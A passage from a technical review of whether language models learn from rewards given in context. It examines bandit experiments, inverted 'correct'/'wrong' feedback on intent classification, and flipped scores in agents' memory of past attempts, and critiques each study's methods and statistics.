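and the loss of the other action as 0. Suppose a model gives blue a probability of 0.8 and green 0.2, and the true losses are 3 and 7. If the program draws blue, the model sees losses of 3.75 for blue and 0 for green. If it draws green, the model sees 0 for blue and 35 for green. Each report is far off, but the averages are correct, because 0.8 × 3.75 = 3 and 0.2 × 35 = 7.

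With this help, GPT-4 did about as well as the bandit versions of the two algorithms. Park and colleagues also tried the hard five-armed task of Krishnamurthy and colleagues. GPT-4's median reward was 0.46 with or without the adjustment, close to Thompson sampling's 0.47. The adjustment mattered more for GPT-4o, reducing the share of runs in which it never chose the best arm in the second half of the game from 20% to zero.

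The filled-in zero makes an untried action look perfect if the numbers are losses, which encourages the model to try it, but worthless if they are rewards. A tester who used this method for both versions of a game could therefore see more exploration under losses even if the model learns well, much as with an algorithm whose estimates start at zero. The program also did part of a reinforcement learner's work, so we can learn less from these results about what the model can do with a raw record.

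In some games, Park and colleagues flipped the losses at three random points, which is closer to a contingency reversal.

### Machines that mirror each other

Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, came closer to the missing experiment. They gave five slot-machine tasks to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral. The machines came in fixed groups, mostly pairs. In each training round, the model chose a machine from one group, and the record then listed the payout from every machine in that group. After 48 to 60 rounds, a transfer test offered the model every possible pair of machines, without feedback.

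One of the tasks included these two pairs. When a machine did not pay or take €1, nothing happened.

| Pair | Worse machine | Better machine |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | +€1 with probability 0.25 | +€1 with probability 0.75 |
| Losses | −€1 with probability 0.75 | −€1 with probability 0.25 |

The second pair is the first with its rewards negated. The machine that more often gives a nonzero reward is therefore the better choice when rewards are gains and the worse choice when they are losses, so a model would have to use the sign of the rewards to learn both pairs.

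Across all five tasks, the models made the better choice in 75% of training rounds with a plain record. Hayes and colleagues plot the individual pairs but don't compare gains and losses numerically, though someone could do so with the public data. Even perfect scores on both pairs would not show a reversal, because the machines had different letters and the model learned about each from scratch. Hayes and colleagues also told the models in this task that avoiding losses is as important as seeking gains, which an ordinary bandit prompt leaves out.

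The study mainly examined relative value, or how well a machine does against the others in its group. In another task, one pair of machines paid about $15 and $18, and a second pair paid about $21 and $24. In the transfer test, the model sometimes had to choose between the $18 machine and the $21 machine. The second pays more, but the first had nearly always beaten its partner in training. In transfer choices between a former winner and a former loser, a player who maximises money picks the former winner 62.5% of the time. The models did so 72% of the time with a plain record, and 93% when the record explicitly showed which machine had done better. Across the tasks, these explicit comparisons raised accuracy in training from 75% to 82% but lowered it in the transfer test from 77% to 73%.

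This bias need not prevent a reversal. Hayes and colleagues describe the value of a reward as

v = (1 − ω) x_abs + ω x_rel

Here x_abs is the reward's position between the lowest and highest rewards seen so far, on a scale from 0 to 1, and x_rel is its position among the rewards in the current round. The weight ω averaged 0.13 with a plain record and 0.26 with comparisons. Negating all rewards turns each position x into 1 − x, so v becomes 1 − v. If a learner starts with estimates of 0.5 and uses a single learning rate, negating the rewards in a fixed record reflects its estimates around 0.5 and reverses its choice within a pair.

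Relative value can even produce a reversal for the wrong reason. One machine in the study always paid $26, and its partner paid $27 in 80% of rounds and $12 in the rest, for an average of $24. The models tended to prefer the machine that paid more in most rounds, even if its average was lower. A player with this preference picks the $24 machine. After negation, that machine loses more than its partner in 80% of rounds, so the player switches to the partner, which loses $26 per round instead of an average of $24. The player has therefore picked the worse machine both times. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by using buttons that pay 1 or nothing, because the button that wins more often then also has the higher average.

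### Learning more from wins than from losses

The mirror image also depends on the learner responding equally strongly to good and bad results. Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning Agents Are Asymmetric Belief Updaters*, tested this by fitting two learning rates to a model's choices:

V ← V + α₊ (r − V) if the reward r is higher than the estimate V

V ← V + α₋ (r − V) if it is lower

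Anthropic's Claude 1.2 played 50 games, each with four casinos that had two slot machines apiece. A machine paid 50 cents or nothing. The fitted learning rates were 0.86 for better-than-expected results and 0.08 for worse-than-expected ones, so a good surprise moved the model's estimate about eleven times as far as an equally large bad one. Seven other models, including GPT-4, showed the same bias, and it persisted in Claude 1.2 when a bad result cost 50 cents. Hayes and colleagues found a milder bias with their plain record, with average rates of 0.48 for results that confirmed a model's choice and 0.17 for results that contradicted it.

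The framing of the task changed the pattern. In some casinos, the record also listed what the other machine would have paid. For that machine the bias reversed, and disappointing results counted more. When the record attributed a round to "someone else", a single learning rate best described Claude's response. The response depended on whether the prompt presented the choice as Claude's own, so Claude was not simply insensitive to low numbers.

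A model's habit of repeating its own choices could explain much of this. In the fitted equations, a player who keeps pressing blue after a loss looks like one who learns little from losses. The habit would not affect how the model learns from someone else's presses. Schubert and colleagues accept that another process may produce the fitted rates, so we can't treat the rates as direct measurements of how the model learns.

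In this study's later experiments, wins earned a point and losses cost one. Half the casinos had machines that won 90% and 60% of the time, and the other half had machines that won 40% and 10%. Swapping wins and losses in the first kind of casino gives the second. Schubert and colleagues pooled the two kinds in their analysis, so their results don't show whether the model handled them equally well.

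### How unequal learning rates slow a reversal

In the earlier ten-round record, blue earned five points in seven presses and green earned one in three. Suppose blue's results were 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, green's were 0, 1, 0, and both estimates start at 0.5. The table compares a learner that uses a rate of 0.5 for all results with one that uses Claude 1.2's fitted rates.

| Learner | Record | Estimate for blue | Estimate for green |
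|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | Original | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Equal rates | Flipped | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Unequal rates | Original | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| Unequal rates | Flipped | 0.89 | 0.98 |

Both learners prefer blue on the original record and green on the flipped one. The first learner's two results are exact mirror images. The second learner's preference is weaker on the original record, at 0.14 in favour of blue, and weaker still on the flipped one, at 0.09 in favour of green. A single win lifts any of its estimates above 0.86, and later losses hardly lower it. If this learner also chooses partly at random, its reversal will look weak.

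Unequal rates do much more harm when the rewards change during play. Suppose the second learner always presses the button with the higher estimate. Its estimate for green is 0.46, after one try that paid nothing, and its estimate for blue is 0.96. From round 51 every new score is flipped, so blue pays in only 30% of rounds. Each zero lowers blue's estimate by 8%, and each win lifts it back above 0.9. Blue's estimate falls below green's only after nine or more zeros in a row, and a run of nine takes 79 rounds on average to appear. If the game ends after round 100, the learner never presses green again in more than half of games.

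The learner with equal rates would value green at 0.25 after one failed press. Two zeros in a row are then enough to make it leave blue, which takes about three and a half rounds on average.

So a learner that uses every reward can reverse its choice on a fixed record and still fail to reverse in live play, which is another reason to test with a fixed record.

### Newer models rarely switch after a failure

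The models tested in 2024 have long been superseded. The closest follow-up, *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026), tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek. In its game, a space explorer visits Planet X or Planet Y in each of 100 rounds and finds either gold coins or nothing. Each model played 200 games per condition.

When X had coins 75% of the time and Y 25%, the models went to X in 95% to 98% of rounds at the least random setting. They switched planets after only 1% to 10% of failed visits. When both planets had coins 25% of the time, the rewards gave no reason to prefer either one, but the models still switched after only 3% to 9% of failures. In at least 90% of these games, they made 80% or more of their visits to one planet.

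The high scores in the unequal game are hard to interpret because X was always the better planet and the models almost always started there. A model that chose X out of habit would have scored well without learning anything. The equal game suggests that habit doesn't fully explain the scores, since at the least random setting Gemini 2.5 made only 61% of its visits to X overall. It must have settled on Y in many games, presumably after early failures on X. Swapping the planets' odds in half of the games would have distinguished learning from habit much better.

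Wang and colleagues also fitted a learning equation to the choices. The typical learning rates were low, from 0.09 to 0.33, and in nearly every condition the preference for the planet with the higher estimated reward was as strong as the fit allowed. A player with these values would be slow to leave a planet that stopped giving rewards. However, they fitted one learning rate for both good and bad results, so the study neither confirms nor contradicts the imbalance Schubert and colleagues found.

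The explorer could never lose coins either. The fitted equation starts its estimates at zero, so gains discourage trying the other planet and losses would encourage it, as with the greedy learner in the two-button game. If the equation is right, these models' reluctance to switch may be partly specific to gains, and they should explore more in a negated version of the game, which would be easy to test.

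### Words, zeros and minus signs

Rewards are harder to negate when they are written in words. In the TextBandit experiment, Lim and colleagues told the model only whether it had earned a token, and never took a token away. Yet the record described a machine that gave no token as having "lost", which could mean either 0 or −1. A numerical record would distinguish the two. To negate this game, a tester would have to replace earned tokens with lost ones and find a new, neutral phrase for the rounds without a token, which would now be the best result.

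As with "correct" and "wrong", a model may avoid a machine described as having "lost" just because of the word's ordinary meaning. If a model reversed its choice when outcomes were described in words but not when they were given as numbers, we would learn that it understands the words, but little about whether it tries to increase a score.

Some models did poorly even when the task was presented in words. Qwen3-4B did well, but the larger Qwen3-8B chose the better machine only 37.5% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 31.6%, about the same as random choice.

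The result for Qwen3-4B also needs some caution because machine 2 was the better one in the two-machine game, so a habit of answering "2" would have looked like learning. Lim and colleagues also report that the model earned 11,150 tokens in 12,500 rounds, although always using a machine that pays 65% of the time would earn only about 8,125. The reported total is exactly 89.2% of the rounds, which is also how often the model chose the better machine, so it is probably the number of those choices rather than the number of tokens.

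Experiments with single gambles suggest that numerical losses can cause a different problem. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models gambles with equal chances of a gain and a loss. For several models that answered without reasoning first, fits to their choices implied that a larger loss made the gamble more attractive. The paper interprets this as a failure to represent the task, since a real preference for losses is unlikely. In a negated bandit, such a model might stay with blue because it misreads −1, even if it responds well to positive rewards. The Qwen3 models that reasoned first gave gains and losses about equal weight.

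Models may also treat gains and losses of the same size differently without misreading the sign. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) asked nine models to rate how gains and losses would feel, and eight gave stronger ratings to gains. On a scale from −1 to 1, Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about 1.00 and losses of the same size at about −0.51. The models' choices may not follow these ratings.

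Results from single gambles are only a rough guide to behaviour in bandits. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) cites a comparison of 20 models in which conversational models chose differently depending on whether the wording emphasised gains or losses, while reasoning models did not. The conversational models also chose differently when the same options appeared as a list of past outcomes instead of a description. A bandit record is also a list of past outcomes, so a tester should check that the model reads minus signs correctly in that format, for example by showing it equally long lists of results for two buttons and asking which has the higher average.

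## What happens when "correct" and "wrong" are swapped in a classification task?

The main experiment on swapped verbal feedback comes from Monea and colleagues (2024, revised 2025). A language model learned to sort customer queries while a program labeled its wrong answers "correct" and its right answers "wrong". The model learned much less than it did with true feedback, but its accuracy still rose. A learner that followed the swapped feedback should have ended with accuracy near zero.

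### Turning customer queries into a bandit

The banking task described earlier uses a collection of queries called Banking77. Monea and colleagues also used CLINC150, a similar collection with 150 intents from many areas of life. Each query, together with the model's guess and the feedback on it, forms one episode. In paraphrase, two episodes might look like this:

```
Query: My transfer to a friend was refused. Why?
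Intent: declined transfer
Feedback: this is correct, well done

Query: When will my new card get here?
Intent: card not working
Feedback: this is wrong, try to do better
```

This is a contextual bandit with 77 arms, one for each intent. Unlike in the two-button game, the model keeps receiving new queries, so it can't just repeat the answer that worked last time. It has to recognize when a new query resembles an old one. A "wrong" message is also much less informative, because it leaves 76 other labels instead of one.

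The models date from 2024 and range from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They include Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. In the code that Monea and colleagues released, a run on either collection lasts 10,000 queries, and after every 500 the program measures accuracy on 500 test queries.

### Three ways to build the record

The study compares three procedures, which differ in what the program puts in the prompt and in how random the model's answers are. The released code gives these settings:

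| Procedure | Episodes the program uses | Episodes in each prompt | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | all | all that fit, favouring recent ones | 1 |
| Naive+ | only those with a right answer | all that fit, favouring recent ones | 2 |
| Stochastic | only those with a right answer | a random tenth | 1 |

Temperature controls how random the answers are. If a model gives one label a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1 at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 changes these to 0.75 and 0.25. The model then tries its second choice more often, which is a crude form of exploration.

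The Stochastic procedure gets its exploration mainly from the prompt. For each new query, it works as follows:

1. The program goes through all stored episodes and includes each one with probability 0.1.
2. The model reads the selected episodes and the new query, and names an intent.
3. The program checks the answer and writes the feedback.
4. If the answer was right, the program stores the episode. Otherwise it discards it.

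If the program has stored 1,000 successes, a prompt will contain about 100 of them, and two successive prompts will share only about ten. Language models are sensitive to which examples they see, so their answers vary as the selection changes. The effect is even stronger early in a run. With ten stored successes, the selection is empty 35% of the time, and the model then answers as if it had no record.

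Monea and colleagues found that the models learned best with enough randomness to encourage exploration and with only the successful episodes in the prompt.

### Swapping the messages

The researchers changed what the record contained to test whether the feedback mattered. The table gives the test accuracy with the Stochastic procedure. The model was apparently Llama 3.1 8B, since the figures for successes alone match those the paper reports for that model elsewhere.

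| Record | Banking77 | CLINC150 |
|---|---|---|
| None, before learning | 17.2% | 24.6% |
| Both right and wrong answers, true feedback | 45.8% | 58.2% |
| Both, inverted feedback | 28.2% | 44.8% |
| Both, no feedback | 30.8% | 38.8% |
| Right answers only | 66.0% | 81.4% |

The feedback clearly made a difference. On Banking77, accuracy rose by 28.6 points when the feedback was true and by 11.0 when it was inverted. On CLINC150, the gains were 33.6 and 20.2 points. A model that ignored the feedback would have improved equally in both conditions.

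With inverted feedback, the model still made 60% of the improvement it made with true feedback on CLINC150, and 38% on Banking77. Monea and colleagues conclude that reward drives the learning and describe these gains as negligible, but that description doesn't fit the figures. With 500 test queries, each accuracy has a standard error of about two percentage points, so rises of 11 and 20 points are far too large to come from the choice of test queries. The gains could still vary between runs, because an early lucky guess affects everything the model sees afterwards.

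The no-feedback condition is a more informative baseline than the starting accuracy, because the model gained about 14 points on each task even without messages. Compared with no feedback, true messages raised accuracy by a further 15 points on Banking77 and 19 on CLINC150. Inverted messages had no consistent effect, lowering accuracy by 2.6 points on Banking77 and raising it by 6.0 on CLINC150. Inverting the messages seems mostly to have removed the benefit of true feedback without teaching the model the opposite lesson.

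About half of the model's gain from the full record with true feedback therefore depended on that feedback, and the model made the rest without it. Of the three possible outcomes, this is the one in which reward matters but choices do not reverse.

The size of these effects is harder to interpret because the model played live instead of reading a fixed record. The messages must have made the conditions diverge at first, but we can't tell how much of the final gap comes from the model reading the messages and how much comes from the better examples it had collected by then.

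### Little to gain from inverted feedback

A model that learns from reward and is told "correct" only when it answers wrongly should learn to answer wrongly every time. When there are many labels, it has little to learn, because most guesses are already wrong. Random guessing among 77 intents is wrong 98.7% of the time, so under swapped feedback nearly every guess would be marked "correct".

| Number of labels | Random guesses that are right | Random guesses called "correct" under inversion |
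|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 77 | 1.3% | 98.7% |
| 150 | 0.7% | 99.3% |

Llama started out better than random guessing because the label names are meaningful, but it still got 82.8% of the Banking77 queries wrong. Inverted feedback would therefore have marked 82.8% of its first answers correct, leaving at most 17.2 points to gain by learning to avoid right answers. With true feedback, it could have gained up to 82.8 points. On CLINC150, it could have gained at most 24.6 points with inverted feedback and 75.4 with true feedback.

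This ceiling makes the test weak. If accuracy on Banking77 had dropped from 17% to 12%, we could not have told whether the model was poor at learning from rewards or simply had few chances to learn. A "wrong" message would have been the model's only sign that anything needed to change, and at first fewer than a fifth of its answers would have received one.

But the ceiling can't explain why accuracy rose. If the model were learning from reward and had nothing left to learn, the share of its test answers marked correct under inverted feedback would have stayed the same. Instead, that share fell from 82.8% to 71.8% on Banking77 and from 75.4% to 55.2% on CLINC150.

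The condition in which Monea and colleagues inverted only 10% of the rewards is harsher than it sounds, because the model starts out mostly wrong. At its initial accuracy on Banking77, 172 of 1,000 answers are right and 828 are wrong. If a random tenth of the messages are inverted, about 155 right answers and 83 wrong ones get praise, so 35% of the praised answers are wrong. This share falls as the model improves, and at an accuracy of 66% it would be only about 5%. The condition therefore tests whether a model can learn despite misleading early rewards. It can't show whether choices reverse, because most messages remain true and even a perfect reward learner should keep preferring the right labels.

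### How accuracy can rise on misleading feedback

One possible explanation is that the model can still learn from a record of mostly wrong answers what real queries look like and which labels belong to the task, as Min and colleagues' work on random labels would suggest.

The right answers may also stand out because they share the same label. Suppose the record has ten queries about refused transfers, and the model gave four of them the right label and the other six a different wrong label each. The right label is then the most common one, so a model that copies the most common label will pick it for the next such query, even without feedback. Under inversion, the four right answers are marked "wrong" and the six wrong answers "correct", but a model that pays more attention to the labels than to the feedback will still pick the right one. This can help only where the model's errors are scattered.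 If it kept confusing two particular intents, copying the most common label would make that mistake more frequent.

There is some evidence that seeing an answer can affect a model's choice more than whether that answer was marked correct or wrong. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) studied six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, that write short commands to operate software tools. He put a failed command and its error message into the record, then measured how likely the model was to write that command again. Among four candidate commands, the probability of repeating the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

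To find the cause of the rise in repetition, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral acknowledgement or a report that the command had succeeded. The neutral version produced most of the rise, so the models were mainly copying the command in the record. Whether the record called the command a failure or a success mattered much less, and in five of the six models the failure message made repetition slightly more likely. When the models had to repair computer programs, error messages made them slightly less likely to repeat the faulty program, but the tendency to copy was much stronger.

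If Llama 3.1 8B behaved the same way on the banking task, inverted messages would do little to push it away from correct answers. But it is several times larger than any model Gumaan tested, and he found that larger models within a family copied less. His commands also came from a fixed procedure rather than the models' own attempts, and he measured repetition at the same decision, whereas the banking task requires the model to apply a verdict on one query to a new one.

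That last difference probably matters a lot. Models can respond strongly to the word "wrong" when it concerns the question they are currently answering. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), a model answered chemistry questions, received a verdict that did not depend on whether it was right, and then answered again. When told that it was wrong, it abandoned 22% to 32% of its correct answers but fixed only about 6% of its incorrect ones. The paper suggests that the model treated the message as an instruction to change its answer, rather than as evidence about whether the answer was right. If a tester asked the same question twice, this would look like a reversal, but it would be little evidence that the model had learned to prefer different answers in future.

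The wording may also matter in longer tasks. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) finds that most of the improvement in its experiments doesn't depend on rewards. It also finds that flipping the scores in a text game hurts performance more when the scores are words such as "success" and "failure" than when they are numbers. So Monea and colleagues' verbal messages may have made the model more likely to respond to the inversion than a 0 or 1 would have.

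Prior knowledge could work against inversion too, if the sensible label influences the model more than the feedback does. Small models have similar trouble with ordinary examples whose labels are deliberately false. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small models cannot flip the meaning of their labels. It swaps "positive" and "negative" for sentiment, and for judgements about whether one sentence follows from another, it replaces each of the three labels with the next one in a cycle. In both cases, the examples show the model which new label to use. Inverted feedback on Banking77 provides no such rule because it praises whatever wrong label the model chose, so the model might see several different labels praised for nearly identical queries.

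### A filter outside the model

Showing the model only its right answers gives the best results in the table. The model scores 20 points higher on Banking77 and 23 points higher on CLINC150 than when it sees the full record with true feedback.

More information shouldn't hurt an ideal learner. A failure rules out only one of the 77 labels, but a learner that understood the messages could at worst ignore the failures. Llama apparently couldn't ignore them, and the paper describes "fundamental limitations in their implicit reasoning about errors". This is consistent with the model partly imitating the wrong answers in its prompt, although failures could also distract it in other ways.

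The filter complicates the claim that the model learns from reward. In the Naive+ and Stochastic procedures, an ordinary program reads the reward and deletes every failed episode before the model sees the record. The remaining episodes all have the same kind of message, so the messages can't help the model tell good answers from bad ones. The model only has to imitate what it sees, because the program has already made the selection that a reinforcement learner would have to make for itself.

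Monea and colleagues compare the filter to REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm from 1992. After answering query x with label y and receiving reward r, REINFORCE changes the weights θ as follows:

θ ← θ + α r ∇ log π_θ(y | x)

The last term is the direction to move the weights to make the answer more likely, and α sets the size of the step. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the algorithm reinforces right answers and does nothing after wrong ones, so discarding wrong answers is a legitimate form of reinforcement learning.

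The comparison applies to the whole system, however, and the system can respond to a reversal quite differently from the model inside it. Suppose we apply two kinds of reversal and keep the filter, which stores an episode only if its reward is above zero:

- A flip gives every wrong answer a reward of 1 and every right answer 0. The program now stores only wrong answers. If the model imitates them, its accuracy falls, and the system appears to reverse even though the model has never looked at a reward.
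- Negation gives right answers −1 and wrong answers 0. No reward is above zero, so the program stores nothing. The model answers every query without a record and stays at about 17% on Banking77.

REINFORCE would make wrong answers more likely under the flip and right answers less likely under negation. The filter matches REINFORCE only when failures earn exactly 0, so the result of a test that keeps the filter would depend as much on the filter's threshold as on the language model. The rows of the results table that include both right and wrong answers are better evidence about the model. In those rows, the model had to use the messages to tell right answers from wrong ones, and it only partly succeeded.

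### Labels without meaning

In the filtered results, the model ends up with a prompt full of correct examples, so a natural objection is that this amounts to supervised learning. Monea and colleagues reply that the model still had to find those examples by exploring.

The reply is strongest when the labels' names give no hint of the intents they stand for. When the labels are ordinary phrases, a model that reads a query about a lost card can guess the intent from the list, so its first successes come from prior knowledge. The researchers therefore repeated the task with abstract labels, and they report that models can still learn.

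Finding the first successes is much harder under these conditions. If all 77 intents are equally common, a model that guesses at random will be right once in 77 attempts on average. To get a correct example for one particular intent, it has to receive a query with that intent and guess the label correctly, which takes about 5,900 queries on average. Guessing at random on all 10,000 queries would leave about 14 intents without a correct example. A model that always gave the same label would be right just as often, but it would collect examples for only one intent. So the model has to vary its guesses, then use its first successes to improve on random guessing.

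This answers the complaint that the model merely recognises sensible names. It also supports calling the complete procedure reinforcement learning, since the system starts with almost no knowledge of the labels and improves through trial and error. But the reply is about how right answers get into the record, not how the model treats answers marked as bad, which is the issue in reversal. A model could be good at getting right answers into the record without ever avoiding an answer because of its score.

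Abstract labels would make a much better reversal test with fewer labels. With 77 meaningless labels, accuracy starts at about 1%, so inverted feedback leaves even less to learn than before. With two, accuracy starts at 50% and can move equally far in either direction. True feedback should move a reward learner toward 100% and inverted feedback toward 0%, while a model that ignores the feedback should do equally well under both. The released code would need few changes to run this test, because it already has separate switches for inverting and omitting the feedback, and a setting that keeps failures in the record.

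## Do models follow flipped scores on their own past attempts?

Unlike the model in the banking task, agents often try a single task repeatedly, with their earlier attempts and scores in the prompt. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) argue that a model in this setting raises its score much as a reinforcement learner would, but they did not test flipped scores. When Kwon and colleagues flipped the scores, performance hardly changed.

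### The case that models learn from their scores

In Song and colleagues' procedure, the model attempts a task, a program adds the answer and its score to the prompt, and the model tries the task again. The word "Reward" precedes each score. The main version alternates between instructions to give an answer completely different from all earlier ones and instructions to give one that gets more reward.

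One task was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 attempted the puzzles and scored its own steps, from 0 if 24 had become impossible to 3 if success was certain. A separate program checked the final answers but didn't show the model the results. After 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles, the model had solved 90% of them at least once, compared with 49% for repeated sampling without memory. Self-Refine and Reflexion, two methods in which the model comments on its attempts in words, reached 47% and 44%.

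For creative writing, GPT-4.1 had to write four paragraphs that ended in four unrelated sentences, and it scored its own texts for coherence. An automatic judge preferred its texts to those from Reflexion in 59% of comparisons, and to the best of 50 independent samples in 94%. ScienceWorld is a text game with 30 school science tasks, such as turning water into ice or steam, each worth up to 100 points. GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points, compared with 83 using Self-Refine and 75 using repeated sampling.

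To check whether the scores mattered, Song and colleagues set every reward to zero and changed nothing else. Performance dropped, which shows that the model responds to the numbers. But a zero marks even correct steps as failures, so a model that avoids failures will abandon good beginnings along with bad ones. Random scores would have shown whether the model needs accurate information, and flipped scores would have shown whether it pursues wrong answers when they are rewarded.

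### A best-so-far curve can rise without learning

The Game of 24 figures count a puzzle as solved if any attempt so far has solved it. This "running maximum" can't fall, and it rises even if the model never learns anything. If a model solves a puzzle with probability p on each independent attempt, it solves it at least once in n attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the model cannot solve half of the puzzles and solves each of the others 12% of the time. It then solves 6% of all puzzles on its first attempt. After 50 attempts, its running maximum is about 50%, although it has not improved at the game. The real figures were very similar, with GPT-4.1 solving 6% of the puzzles in a single attempt and 49% with repeated sampling.

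Greater variety might explain the rise from 49% to 90%, but luck of this kind doesn't. A model that sees its old attempts and is told to try something different will repeat itself less often, whatever the scores are. Song and colleagues tested this by asking for a different answer every time and showing no rewards. The running maximum was significantly lower than with the full procedure. But this version changed the instructions as well as removing the scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scores.

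The paper also has results without this weakness. Song and colleagues plot the quality of the current attempt, and their method did best on that measure too. In the writing comparison, the judge saw the model's 50th text, whereas repeated sampling could use the highest-scoring of its 50. So the later answers were better than the earlier ones, but it is unclear whether they improved because of the scores or because the model had seen more attempts.

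The strongest evidence that the scores matter comes from a smaller experiment. GPT-4.1 mini tried to reproduce the abstracts of 30 scientific papers from their titles. The papers were published after its training data ended. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the model's version. The best of 1,024 independent samples scored 0.44, Self-Refine 0.45 and Reflexion 0.46. The model reached 0.59 after 200 rounds when the prompt included its past attempts and their rewards.

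In the Game of 24, the model can check from the arithmetic that an attempt ended in 36. It can't check a guess about an unseen abstract this way, so the score gives it information it couldn't work out alone. However, this measure doesn't penalise extra words, and a longer text will usually match more of the original. If the texts grew longer as the prompt did, the score could have risen without any learning from reward. A run of this task with false scores would have settled whether the model was learning from reward, but Song and colleagues don't report one.

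### Giving good programs bad scores

Kwon and colleagues ran the missing conditions on ScienceWorld and two collections of programming exercises, HumanEval+ and MBPP+. A program's score is the share of automatic tests it passes. Their main model was Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters.

Each task started with an empty memory. After every attempt, a program added the attempt and a score to the memory, and the model tried again, up to 50 times for programming and 10 times for ScienceWorld. A programming prompt showed at most ten stored attempts, drawn at random. The researchers compared four kinds of score:

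- the true score;
- the flipped score, which is 0.2 for a program that passes 80% of its tests;
- a random score;
- no score at all.

They also ran the model without any memory, and they always graded with the true tests. A reinforcement learner given flipped scores would learn to write programs that fail, so its true pass rate would drop to or below that of the run without memory.

With true scores, the model's pass rate was clearly higher than in the run without memory in all three collections of tasks. With flipped scores, it was still well above that run and closer to the results with true scores. Flipping lowered the pass rate slightly on the programming exercises and made no noticeable difference in ScienceWorld. Random scores and missing scores gave nearly the same curves as true ones. Repeating the ScienceWorld experiment with Llama 3.1 8B gave the same result.

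Statistical tests on 40 tasks per collection support part of this. The table shows how much higher the final score was with true scores than with random scores or none. Programming scores run from 0 to 1, and ScienceWorld scores spanned about 80 points.

| Tasks | True minus random (95% interval) | True minus none (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 0.005 (−0.064 to 0.075) | 0.037 (−0.056 to 0.130) |
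| MBPP+ | 0.028 (−0.042 to 0.098) | 0.014 (−0.064 to 0.091) |
| ScienceWorld | −0.76 (−9.40 to 7.86) | 1.96 (−6.73 to 10.64) |

All six intervals include zero, but they are wide enough to allow a real benefit of several percentage points, and as much as 13 on HumanEval+. The tests also don't compare true scores with flipped scores, which is the comparison that matters most for reversal, so the curves are the only evidence on it.

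### Fourteen pairs out of 360

When the memory grows, the prompts soon differ in more than their scores, so Kwon and colleagues also ran a test with a fixed memory. They collected five attempts for each exercise, put the same five into every prompt and changed only the scores. They tested six models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on 30 exercises from each of the two programming collections, for a total of 360 model-exercise pairs.

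The researchers sorted the pairs into three groups:

| Group | Result with true scores | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No improvement | no better than without memory | 213 |
| Reward-agnostic | better than without memory, but no better than with random scores or no better than with flipped ones | 133 |
| Reward-sensitive | better than without memory, with random scores and with flipped scores | 14 |

Only 14 pairs (3.9%) ended up in the reward-sensitive group. The sorting rule produces much of the contrast between groups, so this low share is weaker evidence that scores don't matter than it appears.

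We can learn little from the 213 pairs without improvement, because the five old attempts produced no gain whose cause we could test by changing the scores. If the scores had no effect in the other 147 pairs and no conditions tied, true, random and flipped scores would each come first about a third of the time, so about 49 pairs would look reward-sensitive by chance. The figure would be somewhat higher because the rule has already selected pairs in which true scores did well. The actual number is far lower. Either true scores made the models worse, which seems unlikely, or there were many ties.

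Ties can easily occur on programming exercises because each result is an average over 15 answers, and a model may solve an easy exercise every time. If it passes all 15 times with true scores, all 15 with random scores and 12 times with flipped scores, the pair is classified as reward-agnostic because the results with true and random scores tied, even though flipping lowered the pass rate. So the 14 pairs can't be used to estimate how often flipping changes the result. Average pass rates with true and flipped scores for the same five attempts would have been far more informative.

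Kwon and colleagues applied the same grouping to the runs with growing memory, and the scores mattered more often in these runs. On MBPP+, about half of the improvement fell into the reward-sensitive group, which is still not much more than the third we would expect by chance.

### Which old attempts does the model copy?

The most informative experiment looks at what the model does with particular attempts. Kwon and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B ten of its earlier programs for an exercise and followed the one with the lowest score and the one with the highest. They measured how much more likely a program becomes when it appears in the prompt:

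ΔLOO(τ\*) = log π_θ(τ\* | q, m, M) − log π_θ(τ\* | q, m, M without τ\*)

Here τ\* is the program they follow, q the exercise, m the general instructions and M the ten old programs. The first term is the log-probability that the model writes τ\* when all ten are in the prompt, and the second is the same quantity with τ\* removed. "LOO" stands for "leave one out". Both terms are averages per token, where a token is a short piece of text such as a word or a symbol.

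Even without any scores, the model became more likely to repeat a program after seeing it. Showing the worst program raised that program's log-probability by 0.416 per token, which makes each token about one and a half times as likely, while showing the best program raised its own by only 0.162.

Adding scores changed these values in the direction that reinforcement learning predicts. A true low score reduced the figure for the worst program from 0.416 to 0.360, and a false high score raised it to 0.474. Kwon and colleagues stress that neither score moves the figure more than 0.058 from its value without scores, which is 14% of the effect of showing the program. Reversal is better tested by comparing the figures under the true and flipped scores. They differ by 0.114, which is still only 27% of the effect of showing the program.

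An increase of 0.058 in log-probability per token makes a 100-token program about 330 times as likely, but the program can still almost never appear. So the researchers also had the model write 500 programs per condition and counted how many had the same structure as the one they were following. The table gives these replay rates.

| What the prompt contains | Worst program | Best program |
|---|---|---|
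| The exercise alone | 0.7% | 1.1% |
| Ten programs, no scores | 3.1% | 1.8% |
| Ten programs, true scores | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| The same, with this program's score flipped | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| True scores, this program first | 2.4% | 5.5% |
| True scores, this program last | 3.2% | 13.2% |

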